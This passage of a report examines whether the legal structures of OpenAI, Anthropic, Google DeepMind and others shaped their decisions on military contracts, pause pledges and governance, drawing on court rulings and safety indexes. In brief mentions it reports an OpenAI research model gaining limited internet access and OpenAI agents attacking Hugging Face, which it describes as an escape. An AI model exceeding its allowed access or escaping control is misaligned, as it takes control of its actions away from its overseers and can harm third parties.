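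The findings on risk carry over to AI much less well. The studies measure risk by how much earnings vary and how much companies borrow, not by harm to the public, and a company with little debt and steady profits could still release a dangerous model. Low debt makes it easier to survive a delay, but OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Slow growth is also a bigger handicap in AI than in beer or insulin. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) suggests that foundation-owned companies may grow slowly because they run short of capital when they cannot sell shares to the public.

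Danish foundations are also under closer supervision than most AI guardians. A government agency, the Foundation Authority, must approve changes to a foundation's charter and can replace its board, though it can't intervene in ordinary business decisions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a comparable role at OpenAI, but Anthropic's trust has no such regulator.

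## Whether the legal form changed what the companies decided

The table lists the answers to the six questions about control for each legal form that an AI developer has used or planned. The Anthropic column describes the company since its listing in November 2026.

| | Share company (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX) | Capped-profit partnership (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | PBC under a foundation (OpenAI since 2025) | PBC with a trust (Anthropic) | Company limited by guarantee (DeepMind's plan) |
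|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and removes the directors? | Stockholders; in practice the founders, except at Microsoft | The nonprofit's board, which chose its own members | The Foundation; stockholders can also remove some by a two-thirds vote | The trust three, the founders three; both must accept the seventh | The members |
| Whom must they serve? | The company and its stockholders | The mission, ahead of investors | Several interests in balance, but only the mission on safety and security | Several interests in balance | The purpose in the company's articles |
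| Who can enforce this? | Stockholders (at SpaceX, only those with 3%) | State attorneys general | Attorneys general and large stockholders | Holders of $2 million of stock | Members |
| Who can change the structure? | The board and stockholders | The nonprofit's board, with Microsoft's consent to major changes | The board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval | The board and the founders; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Three-quarters of the members |
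| Who takes the profits? | Stockholders | Investors up to a cap, then the nonprofit | Stockholders, including the Foundation | Stockholders | Usually nobody; the company keeps them for its purpose |
| Who can stop a release? | Executives or the board | Executives or the nonprofit's board | Executives, the board or a Foundation committee | Executives or a majority of the board | Executives or the board |

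In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) groups OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs as "aligned structuring." The forms in the table differ much more in who chooses the directors than in who can stop a release. Under all of them, executives decide first, and someone else has to object to stop a release.

The US government can also stop a release, whatever the company's legal form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

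Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that a public benefit company is really tested when the public benefit is costly. The companies have made several decisions since 2025 in which the public benefit was costly.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google was an ordinary share company when it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. The pledge was part of the principles it published in 2018, after employees protested against its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google also decided not to renew that contract. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

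Management made this decision, and DeepMind's internal safety councils had no power to veto it. An ordinary share company was free to adopt or drop the pledge. The same was true of "Don't be evil," the motto Google featured in its 2004 prospectus. Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

Companies dropped bans on military use even when they had a governing body meant to protect their mission. OpenAI deleted its ban from its usage policy in January 2024, when the nonprofit still controlled the capped-profit company. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026.

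The reported terms for the separate DeepMind that its founders wanted would have required Alphabet to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons. That might have made it an exception, but the protection would have come from a binding contract and directors willing to enforce it, and a share company could sign the same contract.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US defense department, which now uses the name Department of War, is the best evidence that an AI developer will give up money for a principle. This account relies mainly on the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

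Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

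On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

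#### What the refusal cost

The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is small compared with Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The punishment could cost far more. Anthropic feared losing at least half of its revenue from defense-related customers and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the dispute, and investors raised similar ones. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

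A preliminary injunction on March 26 limited the damage, so the worst of these losses may not have happened. Anthropic still says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is a party to the lawsuit, and outsiders can't easily check its figure.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

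Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted his argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, warning that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had overturned rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

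#### Who refused

Amodei negotiated by email for three months and announced the refusal himself. There is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part, and the directors it chose did not become a majority of the board until April.

Anthropic's PBC status made the refusal easier to defend. The company told the court that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded," and a PBC's directors can openly give up revenue to protect such a purpose. But an ordinary company could also have refused. A manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the business judgment rule would very probably protect its directors. Google, an ordinary corporation, had already given up Pentagon work in 2018.

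The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

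#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported safeguards as "safety theater." He was criticizing a direct competitor, and outsiders would need the full contract to judge whether he was right.

OpenAI had the stronger formal oversight, but a military contract may not count as a safety and security issue under its charter, and the Foundation's safety committee is not publicly known to have reviewed this contract.

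OpenAI and Anthropic, both PBCs with missions to benefit humanity, gave different answers to the same customer. Google, an ordinary share company, also reached an agreement that allows almost any use. If legal form had decided the matter, OpenAI and Anthropic should have given the same answer. The views of the people running each company are a better explanation, and competition probably contributed. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

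### Promises to pause

Anthropic made a decision in the opposite direction that same February, when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer have to pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. The board had to approve the change after consulting the trust, which had no veto. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs with mission guardians, while Google DeepMind and Meta are run for shareholders.

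Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do can lower everyone's standards, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of 12 companies' safety policies. If four developers each promise to pause unless a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, and one breaks its promise, the other three can release their models without breaking theirs.

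The companies make the serious argument that a pause by one developer may achieve little if the rest continue. But the PBC form did not require Anthropic to accept that argument, and its promise was stricter until February. An ordinary company could have made either promise. Any of these companies could also have put its promise in its charter, where changing it would need a stockholder vote, instead of in a policy that the board can rewrite.

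OpenAI paused some work on its own in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behavior. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. It described this second pause in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

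OpenAI lost research time during both pauses, and neither pause depended on competitors stopping too. The pauses are evidence of caution, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's legal form influenced its decisions. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and another escape could have brought more lawsuits and tighter regulation, so a board that cared only about stockholders would also have had good reason to stop and fix the problem.

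The public evidence doesn't establish who ordered the pauses. The Foundation's safety committee had the power to demand them, whereas Anthropic's trustees and Google's internal councils could not have forced their companies to stop. But if OpenAI's executives acted first and the committee merely agreed, the pauses are weak evidence that the Foundation influenced the decision.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

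Anthropic's registration statement gave investors a clearer idea of what it would do for safety if its rivals did not do the same. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its development of more capable models only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI development. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

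A registration statement is a legal document meant to warn investors, so a company has reason to avoid making promises in it that could cost a lot of money. The statement doesn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down alone later. But other developers took a similar position in less formal settings. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Hassabis said he would support a pause, but no company committed to moving first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

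The directors chosen by the trust share responsibility for Anthropic's position. US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement. The trust had chosen three of the six directors in office in October 2026, so at least one of those three must have signed.

An ordinary share company could have told its investors the same thing. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation left its directors free to promise more, but the company chose not to commit itself.

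### Lévesque's study

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is the most direct research on whether legal form affects conduct. It compares the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI in the public interest. The paper came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

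The three companies have similar stated missions but different structures, so a company whose structure protected its mission should have acted differently from the others. OpenAI also changed its structure over time, so its earlier decisions can be compared with its later ones.

Lévesque concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. She attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces the companies to keep raising money. In *Coming Soon*, a summary released two weeks earlier, Lévesque (2026) predicted that stock market listings would further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. She also saw an advantage in listings, because securities law makes a company disclose more and shareholders can campaign for changes.

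Her finding fits most of the decisions described here, including the weaker promises to pause and Google's change of policy on weapons. It fits Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms less well, so it is easier to defend the claim that financial interest usually prevails than the claim that it always does. When Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from defense contractors, Amodei could not have known that refusing would benefit Anthropic financially, though one could argue that it did by helping the company's reputation.

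The Harvard Law Review's *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a similar process as "amoral drift," in which a company gradually moves away from its original commitments. It treated Sam Altman's return in November 2023 as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted. It was not yet clear whether Anthropic could keep to its mission. Kreps raised a related worry in Ortutay's article, asking whether OpenAI and Anthropic would loosen their models' safeguards to compete with freely available Chinese models that answer more questions.

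### How outside graders rate governance

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on governance and accountability in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Type of company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a foundation | C | C |
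| Google DeepMind | Part of a share company | C- | C |
| Meta | Share company | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a share company | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | F | D- |
| xAI | Part of a share company | F | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | F | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | F | F |

The two PBCs have the best governance grades, but the grades partly measure structure itself. One of the four indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so a company can earn credit for having a trust even if the trust has never changed a decision. The other three are how open the company is about its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who reported problems. A company can have a good whistleblowing policy under any legal form.

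The grades also vary widely among companies run for shareholders, from C- at Google DeepMind to F at xAI. The gap between the PBCs and Google is small in the index's section on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both received D+ there, and Google DeepMind received D.

The reviewers' recommendations show that it can be unclear who has the power to stop a release. At Google DeepMind, they could not identify an internal body that can halt deployment without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, they wanted to remove the leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews risks.

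Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. In these frameworks, companies describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

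The median score was 20 percent on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The same imaginary company would have scored 75 percent, so most developers could improve greatly by copying their competitors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company can appoint a risk officer or internal auditors without changing its legal form.

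These scores measure only what companies have written down, a limit Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could follow a vague policy carefully or ignore a detailed one. The ratings also date from 2025, before Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

### Why the evidence is weak

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each special structure has essentially one example. If Anthropic behaves differently from Google, its trust is one possible reason among many, since the two companies also differ in age, size, customers and funding.

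Founders choose their company's legal form, and those who worry about dangerous AI are more likely to create a trust. They would probably have made some cautious decisions without one. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 may therefore reflect Amodei's beliefs rather than the trust's influence. Separating the two would require comparing the same company under different leaders, or the same leaders under different legal forms.

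OpenAI comes closest to the second kind of test, since Altman ran it before and after the October 2025 restructuring. But over the same period its models became much more capable, its costs rose, and two attorneys general began to watch it. Any of these could explain a change in its conduct. xAI had a public purpose for only 13 months, when it was very new, so its case is even less informative.

The reasons for most decisions are private. Trustees may have persuaded Anthropic to delay a model without anyone outside hearing of it. Executives may also drop a risky plan because they expect the people overseeing them to object, which would leave no record of the overseers' influence. The evidence that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay came from Zico Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees have not had to testify about their work, so comparing the two bodies on public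 evidence could be unfair to the trust.

The evidence is also biased in the opposite direction, because companies tend to publicize decisions that make them look principled and have little reason to announce that a guardian raised a concern and was overruled.

### Proposals to make a mission enforceable

The venture capital firm Variant points out in *AI Governance* that a public benefit corporation's mission exists to serve the public, but the public has no right to enforce it. Legislators could let employees, users or state attorneys general sue to enforce the mission. The attorneys general's power over OpenAI currently depends on its nonprofit.

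The main objection to wider rights to sue is that judges would have little to enforce. Variant notes that Veeva, a software company, promises in its charter to make the industries it serves "more productive," and that the food company Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. The benefit of humanity is no easier to measure. A charter could contain a specific promise, such as never releasing a model without an outside test, but a promise precise enough for a court to enforce might be out of date within a year. Competitors could also use these rights to delay a rival's product.

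A law could instead require every frontier developer to have mission guardians, so that a careful company would not be the only one constrained. France has a voluntary version of this. Since 2019, a company that calls itself a *société à mission* has generally needed a committee, with at least one employee on it, to monitor how it pursues its purpose, and an independent body to verify its progress. If the company doesn't comply, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to take away the title, which would be a very mild penalty for a company worth a trillion dollars.

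If guardians were required, someone would also have to choose them. If the company chose them, it could pick people who would never cause trouble. If investors chose them, the guardians would have the same incentives as an ordinary board. Guardians who chose their own successors would create what Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk."

Warwick Business School's *OpenAI do tech firms need a different governance model* goes further and suggests considering the company limited by guarantee. It argues that a large shareholder's interest in returns can bias an ordinary company, and that a hostile buyer could take one over. A company without shareholders avoids both problems. But, as with DeepMind's plan, it is difficult to raise enough money without selling shares.

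Governments could also hold a special share that carries a veto but no claim on profits. Britain kept such "golden shares" in some of the companies it privatized, including Rolls-Royce, and the US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in an AI company could let the state block a change of control, a weakening of the company's mission or the release of a dangerous model.

In the Pentagon dispute, the US government wanted Anthropic to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and punished it for refusing. If the government had held a veto over Anthropic's major decisions, it could have used the veto to get those limits removed. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls a different proposal, for the government to own ordinary stakes in AI companies, "fundamentally unworkable." A share without dividends would at least avoid giving the state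 a financial interest in faster growth.

Outside evaluators are the least disruptive option, and Anthropic has said it would accept them. They could test models before release, check whether the company had followed its own policy, and tell a regulator or the public what they found. This would help under any legal form, because directors, trustees and stockholders all depend on information that executives now control. But evaluators need the company's cooperation to see anything important, and they can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives someone that power.

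Developers have been slow to suggest what such a law should contain. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules."

California's law SB 53 is a step toward making the companies' own promises binding. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Because each company writes its own framework, the easiest way to avoid a fine is to promise less.
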